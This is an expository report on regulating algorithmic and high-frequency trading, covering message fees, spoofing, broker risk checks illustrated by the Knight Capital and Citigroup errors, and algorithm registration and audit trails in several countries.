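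In a model of resting times by Cartea and Wang, market makers offer the smallest number of shares the exchange allows. OFCE's *High frequency trading and regulatory policies* reports more favourable results from computer simulations, in which both resting times and cancellation fees reduced volatility and made flash crashes rarer. However, it presents the choice as one between stability and resilience. Simulated traders follow the rules their designers give them, so these results are weaker evidence than data from exchanges that have charged fees.

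### Fees in four countries

Italy's fee did the most visible damage. Friederich and Payne paired 51 large and medium-sized Italian companies' shares with similar ones from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium. They followed both groups for two months before and after the fee began, and calculated:

effect of the fee = change in the Italian shares − change in the foreign shares

Depth fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the five best price levels. Trades moved prices about 45% more than before. Spreads did not change relative to the foreign shares. Depth also fell across all trading venues combined, so traders hadn't simply moved their orders elsewhere.

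Some of the lost depth could have been fake, since spoofers' orders also make a book look deeper. But removing fake orders shouldn't make real trades move prices more, so most of the lost depth was probably genuine. The euro debt crisis is a more serious complication because it may have affected Italian shares more than the foreign ones, although the researchers adjusted for each share's volatility.

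The effect was surprisingly large for such a small fee. A study by the Italian regulator found that only seven firms had averaged more than 100 orders per trade before the fee. Yet the exchange's overall ratio fell from a range of 30 to 200 to 10 or less. Friederich and Payne suspect that the few HFT firms affected were afraid of provoking harsher measures from the regulator, which had asked for the fee. If so, the Italian results show the combined effect of a fee and an implied threat.

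Canada's regulator used to charge trading firms for market surveillance based on how many trades they made. In 2012 it began to count order messages too. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that spreads immediately widened by 9% as HFT market makers pulled back. Firms didn't know how large their bills would be until the end of the month, and this uncertainty may have done more than the charge itself to make them cautious.

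Oslo's exchange tried to spare market makers. It charged 0.05 kroner for each message above 70 per trade, but exempted orders that lasted more than a second and changes that improved an order's price or size. Jørgensen and colleagues compared shares that had exceeded 50 messages per trade on at least one day in early 2012 with shares that had not. They also compared each share's trading in Oslo with its trading on the largest rival exchange for that share. Depth, spreads and volatility did not get worse.

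India introduced a fee in 2009 and doubled its rate in 2013. Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas (2015), in the working draft *Do regulatory hurdles on algorithmic trading work?*, studied both changes using futures on the shares of 50 large companies. The National Stock Exchange introduced the fee, without exemptions, to protect its computers. Daily messages fell by about half, and the average order-to-trade ratio fell from 4.9 to 4.1. Spreads widened and trades moved prices further, even though prices had become less volatile, which would normally narrow spreads. The market regulator ordered the 2013 increase to restrain HFT. By then the fee had several exemptions, including for designated market makers and for orders within 1% of the last traded price, and neither the ratio nor market quality changed much.

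| Fee | Messages that counted | Traders' response | Market quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, 2012 | All new orders | Ratios collapsed | Less depth, same spreads |
| Canada, 2012 | Orders and trades | HFT market makers pulled back | Spreads 9% wider |
| Oslo, 2012 | Mainly orders changed or cancelled within a second | Ratios fell | No worse |
| India, 2009 | All order messages | Ratios fell by about 15% | Wider spreads |
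| India, 2013 | Orders far from the last price, except market makers' | Little change | Little change |

### Whether the exemptions explain the difference

Jørgensen and colleagues think Oslo avoided harm because its exemptions protected orders that supply liquidity. India is a useful test because one exchange there charged fees both with and without exemptions. Market quality worsened only under the fees without exemptions, which is consistent with their explanation.

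But the Indian fee of 2013 also failed to change traders' behaviour, and a fee that nobody responds to can't do much harm. To support the explanation fully, a fee would have to reduce messages without reducing liquidity. Of these cases, only Oslo seems to fit, and the fee may not have caused much of the reduction there. The average ratio fell from 24.4 in autumn 2011 to 17.3 in the first five months of 2012, mostly before the exchange announced the fee. After the fee began, it was 16.7.

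The evidence on individual firms is stronger. Those with very high ratios in a share in May 2012 had much lower ratios in the same share that September. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, since firms selected for an extreme month usually have a more ordinary one later. Oslo's fee also differed from Italy's in that it gave firms a month to offset a burst of orders with quieter days, while Italy calculated its ratio daily.

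The exemptions are still a sensible precaution. A fee on all messages falls most heavily on market makers, who send more messages per trade than other HFT firms, and the markets that charged for every message lost liquidity. It is less certain that a fee with exemptions reduces messages enough to be worth having.

India has since widened its exemptions. SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026), a circular from the market regulator that took effect on 6 April 2026, exempts designated market makers from penalties for high ratios on the algorithmic orders they place in that role. Other traders' algorithmic orders are exempt if they are within 0.75% of the last traded price or, for share options, within 40% or 20 rupees of that price, whichever is more. MSEI's *Circular 18850* shows that the range for options used to be 0.75% as well. For an option that last traded at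 10 rupees, the old range exempted only orders within 0.075 rupees of that price. Now any order up to 30 rupees is exempt, so the penalty hardly affects trading in cheap options.

The EU regulation sets a common way to calculate the ratio of orders to trades but lets each exchange set its own maximum. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, proposed a single maximum for each type of asset. The European exchanges' trade group opposed this, arguing that the limit should depend on what each exchange's computers can handle (FESE, 2021). That makes sense if the purpose is to prevent congestion. Khomyn and Putniņš's model suggests another reason to let limits differ, because a common limit would be hardest on market makers at small exchanges.

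### Spoofing

US law has banned spoofing in futures markets since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" (quoted in Kluchenek 2013, *Deterring Disruption*). King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* explains that the purpose may be to move the price by creating a false impression of supply or demand.

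Suppose a spoofer wants to sell 200 shares when the highest bid is $9.99. The spoofer posts orders to buy 5,000 shares at $9.98. Other traders mistake these for real demand and raise their bids to $10.01. The spoofer sells them the 200 shares, cancels the buy orders and makes $4 more than by selling at $9.99. A program can repeat this all day. In *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, the CFTC alleged that the defendants did something similar, cancelling their spoof orders and almost simultaneously trading in the opposite direction with the people they had misled.

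In the best-known case, US prosecutors charged the London trader Navinder Sarao in 2015. They alleged that he used a program to keep several large sell orders in the E-mini book slightly above the best selling price. The program moved the orders with the market, so they added to the apparent supply but rarely traded. It was running on 6 May 2010, and Sarao switched it off shortly before the steepest part of that day's crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a US judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. The guilty plea did not settle how much his orders had contributed to the crash.

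Order-to-trade ratios are a poor defence against such schemes. The spoofer in the example needs only one large deceptive order for each real trade, so its ratio by number of orders could be lower than an honest market maker's. The EU's ratio by volume is more likely to expose the scheme, since the deceptive order is 25 times the size of the real one, but the spoofer could lower that ratio with ordinary trading.

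Dalko and Wang (2018) argue in *How Effective are the Order-to-Trade Ratio and Resting Time Regulations?* that resting times deter spoofers better than fees do, because a spoofer can calculate a fee in advance but can't know whether someone will trade with an order that has to stay in the book. If another trader sold 5,000 shares to the spoofer at $9.98 before the resting time was up, a further fall of one cent would cost the spoofer $50, far more than the $4 it hoped to gain.

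The argument for minimum resting times is strongest for orders at or near the best price. Spoofers often place their orders further away, as Sarao's program did, and a resting time of a second or less adds little risk there on most days. The rule also exposes every honest market maker at the best price to sniping. Farmer and Skouras agreed that resting times would make spoofing much harder, but opposed them because of the sniping. They suggested charging for very short-lived orders instead, if those orders do cause harm, which is close to what Oslo did.

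Punishing spoofers directly avoids this cost to market makers but requires proof of intent. Intent is hard to prove because honest traders also cancel most of their orders, and a spoofer may trade amounts too small to move the price noticeably. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design* (2024) points out that investigators may have to use the trading algorithm as evidence of what its owner intended. To do so, they must first trace the orders to the program that sent them.

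## Risk checks and kill switches at trading firms and brokers

A trading program that does harm by mistake is easier to stop than a spoofer's program, which does what its owner intends, because software can compare each order with a few simple limits before the order reaches the exchange. The SEC required such checks in Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. Firms had to comply with most of the rule from July 2011. The EU's version is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, part of the MiFID II rules.

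### One order through the checks

Suppose a client's program sends its broker an order to buy 5,000 shares at up to $10.05 each, or $50,250 in all, when the best selling price is $10.01. The broker's software might apply these limits (the numbers are invented):

| Check | Limit | What it would block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price collar | 3% from the current price | The same order at $100.50, after a slip with the decimal point |
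| Size limit | $500,000 per order | An order for 500,000 shares, after someone typed two extra zeros |
| Credit or capital limit | $1 million in total | This order, if the client already has $960,000 at stake |
| Duplicate check | 10 identical orders a second | A program stuck in a loop |
| Message throttle | 100 messages a second | A program that keeps entering and cancelling orders |

The first two checks need only the order and the current price. The others need a running count. For the credit limit, the software has to include orders that are still waiting in the book, because they could all trade at once:

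value of positions + value of open orders + value of the new order ≤ limit

The SEC's rule requires firms to block orders with an unreasonable price or size, orders that look like duplicates, and orders that would take a client or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. RTS 6 requires price collars, limits on order value, order volume and the number of messages, and market and credit limits. In place of an explicit duplicate check, it requires firms to switch off a strategy automatically after a set number of repeated executions, and only a designated staff member may switch it back on. Both sets of rules let firms choose the limits.

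### Who controls the checks

Under the US rule, the broker whose connection carries the order to the exchange must control the checks, even if the client runs its own. As a narrow exception, SEC staff allow a broker to hand some of the regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

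RTS 6 requires every investment firm that trades by algorithm to run its own risk checks. If the firm reaches the exchange through a broker's connection, the broker must run a separate set of checks, and only the broker may change their limits. A trading firm that is a member of the exchange has only its own checks, which is why RTS 6 also requires someone independent of the trader to monitor the trading in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds.

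RTS 6 specifies in more detail than the US rule what a firm must do before a program goes live. The firm must test the program away from the live trading system, check that it communicates properly with the exchange, and get approval from someone chosen by senior management. It must also set limits beforehand on the number of securities the program trades, the size of its orders and positions, and the number of exchanges it uses. Once a year, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

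EU rules require each firm to have a kill function, a last resort that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on every exchange. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. ESMA (2017) explained that a firm does not have to connect all its systems to a single button. The US rule doesn't list a kill function, but the SEC has penalised a broker partly because its staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

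### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

That broker was Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router received customers' orders, known as parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. Until 2003 Knight used a feature of the router called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. Knight then stopped using the feature but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop when a parent order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the move.

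In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

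From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

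In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

A size limit on each order would not have helped, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight had a price collar, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. The SEC identified two required controls that were missing. The first was a check on orders leaving the router, which could have compared the outgoing child orders with the incoming parent orders. The second was a firm-wide capital limit that stopped orders automatically. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2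 million limit, but nothing happened when the account exceeded it. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted the orders almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen, which didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The two missing controls would have prevented the disaster whatever its cause, while a second check of the servers or someone reading the e-mails would have caught only this particular mistake. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders too. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC (2013) case, the first under the market access rule.

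### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading company had most of the checks that Knight lacked, but still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for units of an index. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system prepared orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. That field's data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale.

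At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, on individual orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss, on orders above $50 million, orders above 30% of a stock's average daily volume, and baskets above $100 million. The trader could dismiss all the soft blocks with one click without reading them, and did. Reading the basket warning wouldn't have helped, because it stated only that the value couldn't be calculated with data missing. A final box showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

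The orders then went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold the remaining $1.4 billion. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. One check suspended the order for a stock if the stock's price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed it, so this check stopped only eight orders.

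Two monitoring teams missed the problem. One was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't pass on 284 alerts about very large orders. While the market was falling, it phoned trading desks and read newswires to find out why. The other team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent its first e-mail 20 minutes after the trading had stopped. The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07 after seeing a large and growing short position. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders and succeeded at 9:10.

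The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

The most important missing check was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by the time of the mistake its limit was $4 billion. The London desk got the same limit 11 days after the mistake. That limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it is about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so an order with one extra zero would get through. A hard block has to allow the largest genuine trade, so soft blocks and attentive staff have to catch smaller errors.

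### How often the checks fail

There seems to be no public count of how many faulty orders get past these checks. Citigroup's internal auditors judged 79% of the controls they tested in the London desk's line of business effective in 2018, and 61% in 2020. The ratings measure how well the controls were designed and run, not the share of faulty orders they stopped. Another audit in 2020 found that nobody was monitoring how often traders dismissed soft blocks. Nearly two years later, a trader dismissed more than 600 of them at once.

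Checks can also fail together. In 2021 Citigroup switched off some controls in its order router because another system already performed them, but a software bug had switched off the other system's check too. The router sent more than a million child orders for a single stock at about 600 a second. At that rate, sending them would take about half an hour. The exchange noticed before Citigroup, whose monitors had received no alert because the alerts came from the check that was off.

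The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade for their own account and found adequate checks on orders at all of them. At some firms, it also found weaknesses in testing, unclear responsibility for the controls, and compliance staff who didn't understand them well. The FCA asked two of the ten for formal assurances that they would improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review relied heavily on the firms' own assessments, which can be wrong, as Knight's 2011 assessment had also concluded that its controls complied.

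In response to the 2022 crash, ESMA and national regulators examined the checks across the EU in 2024 and found that most firms had them but that the quality varied. ESMA's nonbinding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) addresses several of the weaknesses at Knight and Citigroup. Under the briefing, a block doesn't count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the order again. Firms should apply size limits to parent orders, to child orders and to the running total of child orders. The limit on the running total would catch a loop like Knight's. Firms should also count how often each check is triggered, and consider the risks of trading signals from AI systems when they set limits. If regulators collected and published those counts, outsiders could begin to judge how well the checks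 work.

Penalties for less dramatic failures can be small. Nasdaq Texas, a US exchange, fined TD Securities $85,000 under the market access rule, partly because the firm had no proper system for reviewing dismissed soft blocks until July 2025 (FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*). In what appears to be the same case, FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a price check set at 5%, above the exchange's 3% guideline for obvious errors. The check also didn't apply when clients electronically changed an order they had already sent.

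### Many sound programs selling at once

All these checks compare a firm's orders with that firm's own limits, so they can miss many firms selling at once. On 6 May 2010 the HFT firms sold 2,000 E-mini contracts worth about $110 million. Kirilenko and colleagues counted 16 such traders, so the average sale was about $7 million, which no sensible size or credit limit would block. Forty firms that each sold $35 million of European shares at the same moment would together sell as much as Citigroup did by mistake, without setting off any warnings. A price collar doesn't help much either, because it usually moves down with the current price.

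Some of the requirements may even make firms withdraw from the market together. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their market and credit limits as prices and liquidity change, and lists an orderly withdrawal among the possible responses to an alert. Both are prudent for a single firm, but in a crash many firms may withdraw at once, as they did on 6 May 2010. A kill switch cancels all of a firm's orders, including offers to buy. It also leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold, as Knight found.

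Testing is similarly limited because a firm can't find out how its program and its competitors' programs would react to one another. RTS 6 requires firms to make sure that a program will not contribute to disorderly trading and will keep working under stress. Some of the firms in the FCA's review test their programs on data from past crises, but recorded prices don't respond to the program's orders, and a firm has no access to its competitors' programs. A broker can at least add up its own clients' orders, and the US rule requires it to limit that total. Only the exchange receives orders from all firms, and in 2010 the E-mini stopped falling only after the exchange halted trading for five seconds.

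## Registering and tagging trading algorithms

Risk checks are meant to stop a bad order before it reaches the exchange. When they fail, or when many properly working programs sell at once, supervisors must work out who sent which orders. After the crash of 6 May 2010, that took almost five months. Several countries have since made firms register their algorithms or label their orders, partly to speed up such investigations.

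### Four kinds of registration

People use the word "registration" for four different measures. A supervisor can license the trading firm, certify the people who design its programs, require the firm to report each program or get approval for it, or require a tag on each order that identifies the program that sent it. Suppose a share falls 8% in ten seconds. Each measure gives the supervisor something different to work with:

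| Measure | What the supervisor can find out | What it can do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence for the firm | Which company is answerable | Demand records, fine the firm or withdraw its licence |
| Certified developers | Who designed or supervised the program | Question those people or bar them from the industry |
| Reported or approved algorithm | What the firm said the program would do | Compare the description with the actual orders |
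| Tagged orders | Which orders the program sent, and when | Reconstruct its part in the fall |

Only the tag directly links a trading program to a fall in prices. But the tag is just a code, so the supervisor also needs the power to make the firm explain it.

### Germany and the EU

Germany's HFT Act, which took effect in May 2013 according to FIA's *Regulating automated trading* (2014), required HFT firms to hold a licence even if they traded only their own money. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, says the requirement also covers firms that trade through an exchange member's connection. Firms that already had a licence, or could use one from another EU country, did not need a second one. According to Ortkemper's *Overview on HFT Act* (2013), supervisors can also demand details of a firm's trading systems, strategies, parameters and limits, and traders must flag orders that an algorithm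 generates. Flagging began on the Frankfurt exchange in April 2014.

MiFID II extended similar duties to the whole EU in January 2018, and the German rules remain in force alongside it. A firm must notify its own supervisor, and the supervisor of each exchange it uses, that it trades by algorithm. It does not have to list every program or wait for approval. BaFin's *Algorithmic trading and high-frequency trading* explains that Germany's federal states supervise the country's exchanges, so a firm that trades on the Frankfurt exchange notifies the state of Hesse.

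In the EU, exchanges' order records and firms' trade reports have one field for the person or algorithm that decided to trade and another for the one that carried out the trade. The firm must give each algorithm its own code and use it consistently. If one program at a firm decides to sell and another splits the sale into small orders, a supervisor can tell which program did which.

But each firm chooses its own codes. If ten firms buy the same program, it will appear under ten unrelated codes. A supervisor looking for a common cause would have to ask all ten firms what their codes refer to.

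### Certifying developers in the United States

Since January 2017, FINRA has required some developers at its member firms to register as securities traders and pass an exam. The rule covers those mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, and those who supervise this work day to day.

The exam tests knowledge of trading rules, and FINRA does not review the code. The requirement could make a lead developer more likely to recognise that a strategy amounts to manipulation, and it gives FINRA someone to hold responsible. It would probably have done little to prevent Knight Capital's failure in 2012, which began with a mistake in installing code rather than in designing a strategy.

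### Order-rate thresholds in India and China

India's rules extend to individual investors. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the market regulator SEBI, covers people who send orders from their own programs through a broker's programming interface. They must register an algorithm with the exchange if it sends more orders per second than a threshold, which the exchanges set at 10. The circular also distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic the user can see, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic is hidden, and sets stricter rules for sellers of black boxes.

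Every order that arrives through such an interface counts as algorithmic and needs a tag. Below the threshold, orders carry a generic tag that begins with twelve fours, according to the National Stock Exchange (NSE, 2025). The exchange can see that a program sent the order, but not which program. Generic tags spare small investors the trouble of registering, but they also hide when many investors are running the same program. If 1,000 investors each ran a copy at 9 orders a second, the exchange would receive 9,000 orders a second with nothing in the tags to connect them.

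The framework was due to start in August 2025. After brokers and software sellers asked for more time, SEBI postponed it to October and then phased it in, requiring all brokers to comply by 1 April 2026.

China requires the most information in advance. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules for program trading in shares in May 2024, and the stock exchanges' detailed versions took effect in July 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading* lists what investors must report before they start program trading, including their capital, borrowing, strategies and software. They must report any major change within five trading days. High-frequency traders must also report their maximum order rates and daily order counts.

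The exchanges define high-frequency trading by number, as Global Times' *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading* (2025) reported. These are the thresholds in the three systems:

| Where | Threshold | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | An average of 2 messages a second in one security, or 4 across one exchange | The firm counts as high-frequency and needs a licence |
| India, individual investors | More than 10 orders a second | The investor must register the algorithm |
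| China, shares | More than 300 orders and cancellations in one second, or 20,000 in a day, from one account | Extra reporting and closer monitoring |

China's daily limit of 20,000 messages is easy to reach. An account would reach it by averaging 1.4 messages a second over the four-hour trading day, or by sending 300 a second for 67 seconds. A single burst of 301 messages in one second also makes an account high-frequency in China, but would hardly affect the average that the EU uses. China's futures markets have relied on an informal definition, which Chambers' *CSRC Released the Provisions on Futures Program Trading* gives as 20 or more orders within one second, at least 20 times in a day.

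Chinese exchanges also use their powers quickly. In February 2024, before these rules were in place, they banned a leading fund, Lingjun Investment, from trading for three days because of abnormal selling the day before, according to China Daily's *Quant trading rules to boost confidence* (2024). To impose the ban, they needed only to know which accounts had sold. An accurate strategy report would help with the harder question of whether a program had malfunctioned or worked as intended. The CSRC seems to have doubted that the reports would be accurate, since Xinhua's *China to draw "red line" on algorithmic trading* (2024) reported plans to improve checks on reported information.

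### The fight over source code

The most ambitious American plan, Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), was never adopted. The CFTC, which regulates futures, proposed it in December 2015. It would have required trading firms with direct electronic access to futures exchanges to register with the agency, and required firms, brokers and exchanges to run specified risk controls.

The most disputed part of the proposal concerned source code, the human-readable text of a program. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* explains that firms would have had to store the source code of their trading algorithms and let CFTC staff inspect it without a subpoena, a formal legal demand for evidence. They would also have had to record who made each major change to the code, when, and why, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles*.

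Trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret. A leak from a government computer could let competitors copy a strategy or trade against it. The CFTC's revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), would have required the commissioners to approve each request for code, but would still have allowed requests without a subpoena. Critics also called the plan too prescriptive and said its risk controls could duplicate existing ones.

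The CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020, specifically rejecting the new registration duty and access to source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called such access a "significant, and likely unconstitutional, overreach", according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal*. Two commissioners dissented. Dan Berkovitz thought the comments on the plan deserved proper evaluation. Rostin Behnam objected to dropping a proposal that the CFTC had issued unanimously, and questioned what its replacement would add.

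The CFTC adopted the replacement in December 2020, and it is still in force. It sets three principles for exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles leave the choice of controls to each exchange and place no duty directly on trading firms.

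Losing routine access to code probably matters little when regulators investigate a single firm. The SEC traced Knight's failure to disused code using only its ordinary investigative powers. A log of changes might have helped more, by prompting someone at Knight to ask why the old code was still on the servers. Code also shows only part of what a program will do, because much depends on the settings its user chooses, as with the mutual fund's sell program on 6 May 2010.

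### The dealer rule

US law requires dealers, but not ordinary traders, to register, so the SEC tried to register more trading firms by broadening the definition of "dealer". Its rule, adopted by three votes to two in February 2024, would have covered firms that played a significant part in supplying liquidity. Venable's *Federal Judge Finds SEC Dealer Rule Outside Statutory Authority* (2024) explains that these firms would have had to register and join a self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal District Court Vacates the Security and Exchange Commission's Expanded Dealer Rule* adds that observers thought the definition would have covered even the Federal Reserve if the SEC had not exempted it.

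Trade groups for private funds and for the cryptocurrency industry sued in Texas. On 21 November 2024 a federal judge struck down the whole rule because the SEC had no legal authority to make it. The SEC dropped its appeal in February 2025. The ruling limits what the SEC can do without a new law, but it did not address whether registration would make markets safer. Firms outside the old definition of a dealer remain unregistered, although their orders still pass through brokers' risk checks.

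### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The main American tool for tracing orders is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in US shares and options. Before it existed, regulators had to combine records in different formats from many exchanges and brokers. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this process cumbersome and prone to error. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to plan the CAT. It approved their plan in 2016, and they finished building the database in July 2024.

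Suppose an investor sends an order for 10,000 shares to one broker, which passes it to a second, which splits it among three exchanges. Each broker and exchange reports its own part, with identifiers that match those of the companies before and after it. The CAT joins the reports into a chain and gives the whole chain one number. Investigators can then trace a suspicious trade back to the original order, or trace the order forward to every trade it led to.

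The final chains are ready at 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day after the order. Regulators used to receive a provisional version the next day, but since a cost-cutting change in March 2026 they get it only when the SEC requests it, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). Because of these delays, regulators can use the CAT to reconstruct a crash but not to stop one.

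The CAT also has gaps. The rules do not require a code for each algorithm, so the CAT identifies only the firm or account, and investigators must ask the firm which program was responsible. It leaves out futures, although the crash of 6 May 2010 began in the E-mini futures contract. Firms' clocks also limit its precision. Rules that the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds. That is precise enough to follow a fall over several minutes, but far too coarse to follow races between HFT firms, which can be decided by a few microseconds. The EU requires HFT firms' clocks to be accurate to 100 microseconds.

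Cost has caused the longest dispute. In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year and to process 14.6 trillion records. In 2024 the CAT received 154 trillion, and its first 2025 budget was nearly $250 million. Cloud storage and processing cost $135 million in 2024, or less than a dollar per million records, so the total is high because of the number of messages. Options quotes alone rose from about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 244 billion by March 2025. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is $156 million.

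In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the SEC's funding model for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the CAT costs charged on each trade evenly between the exchange (or FINRA), the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents have also challenged the replacement in court.

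Privacy campaigners and some brokers object to the government keeping a record of everyone's trades in one place. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, calling the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC stopped requiring social security numbers in 2020 and most names and addresses in 2025, and in January 2026 it ended the reporting of such details altogether. Investigators must now ask brokers through an older system to identify a customer. This delays inquiries into individuals more than those into trading algorithms, because the CAT still identifies the brokers that handled an order.

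On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself, with money from Congress, and to cut its annual costs by more than $100 million. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as now. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the present system continues until the SEC adopts a final rule.

### Evidence on effects

Researchers have studied these rules far less than halts or speed bumps. The main result, on the German act, comes from Haferkorn's *High-Frequency Trading and its Role in Fragmented Markets*, which compared the prices of the same large companies' shares on different exchanges. For example, the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices might be €50.00 in Frankfurt and €50.02 on the rival exchange BATS Chi-X. Fast traders normally close such gaps by buying on one exchange and selling on the other. Haferkorn found that the gaps widened after the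 act, which suggests that HFT firms were doing less of this trading.

The finding is a reason for caution about the act as a whole, but it is weak evidence about registration, because the same law also introduced charges for excessive messages and limits on order-to-trade ratios. Similar charges reduced liquidity in Italy and Canada, so these could have widened the gaps even if licences and flags had no effect.

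No published study seems to isolate how FINRA's exam, the EU's algorithm codes or China's reports have affected market stability, and India's framework is too new for much evidence. A fund's chief economist, quoted in Global Times, predicted that China's exchange rules would reduce volatility. Nobody seems to have measured how much faster investigations have become, although that is the benefit one would most expect.

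### Recording programs that interact

A register lists programs one at a time, but the worst failures come from how programs react to one another. BaFin warns of a "cascade effect" in which one algorithm's trades trigger others, and Conventus Law's *CSRC Issues the Administrative Rules for Program Trading in the Securities Market* notes the CSRC's concern that strategies may converge and programs may trade in step.

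A register could help if the supervisor added up its entries. Suppose 40 funds each hold 5 billion yuan of shares and report that they cut their holdings by a fifth when volatility passes a certain level:

possible selling = 40 × 5 billion yuan × 20% = 40 billion yuan

None of the 40 reports would look alarming alone. But their total is only as accurate as the descriptions in them. A simple total can also be too low, because each fund's selling may raise volatility and push other funds over their limits.

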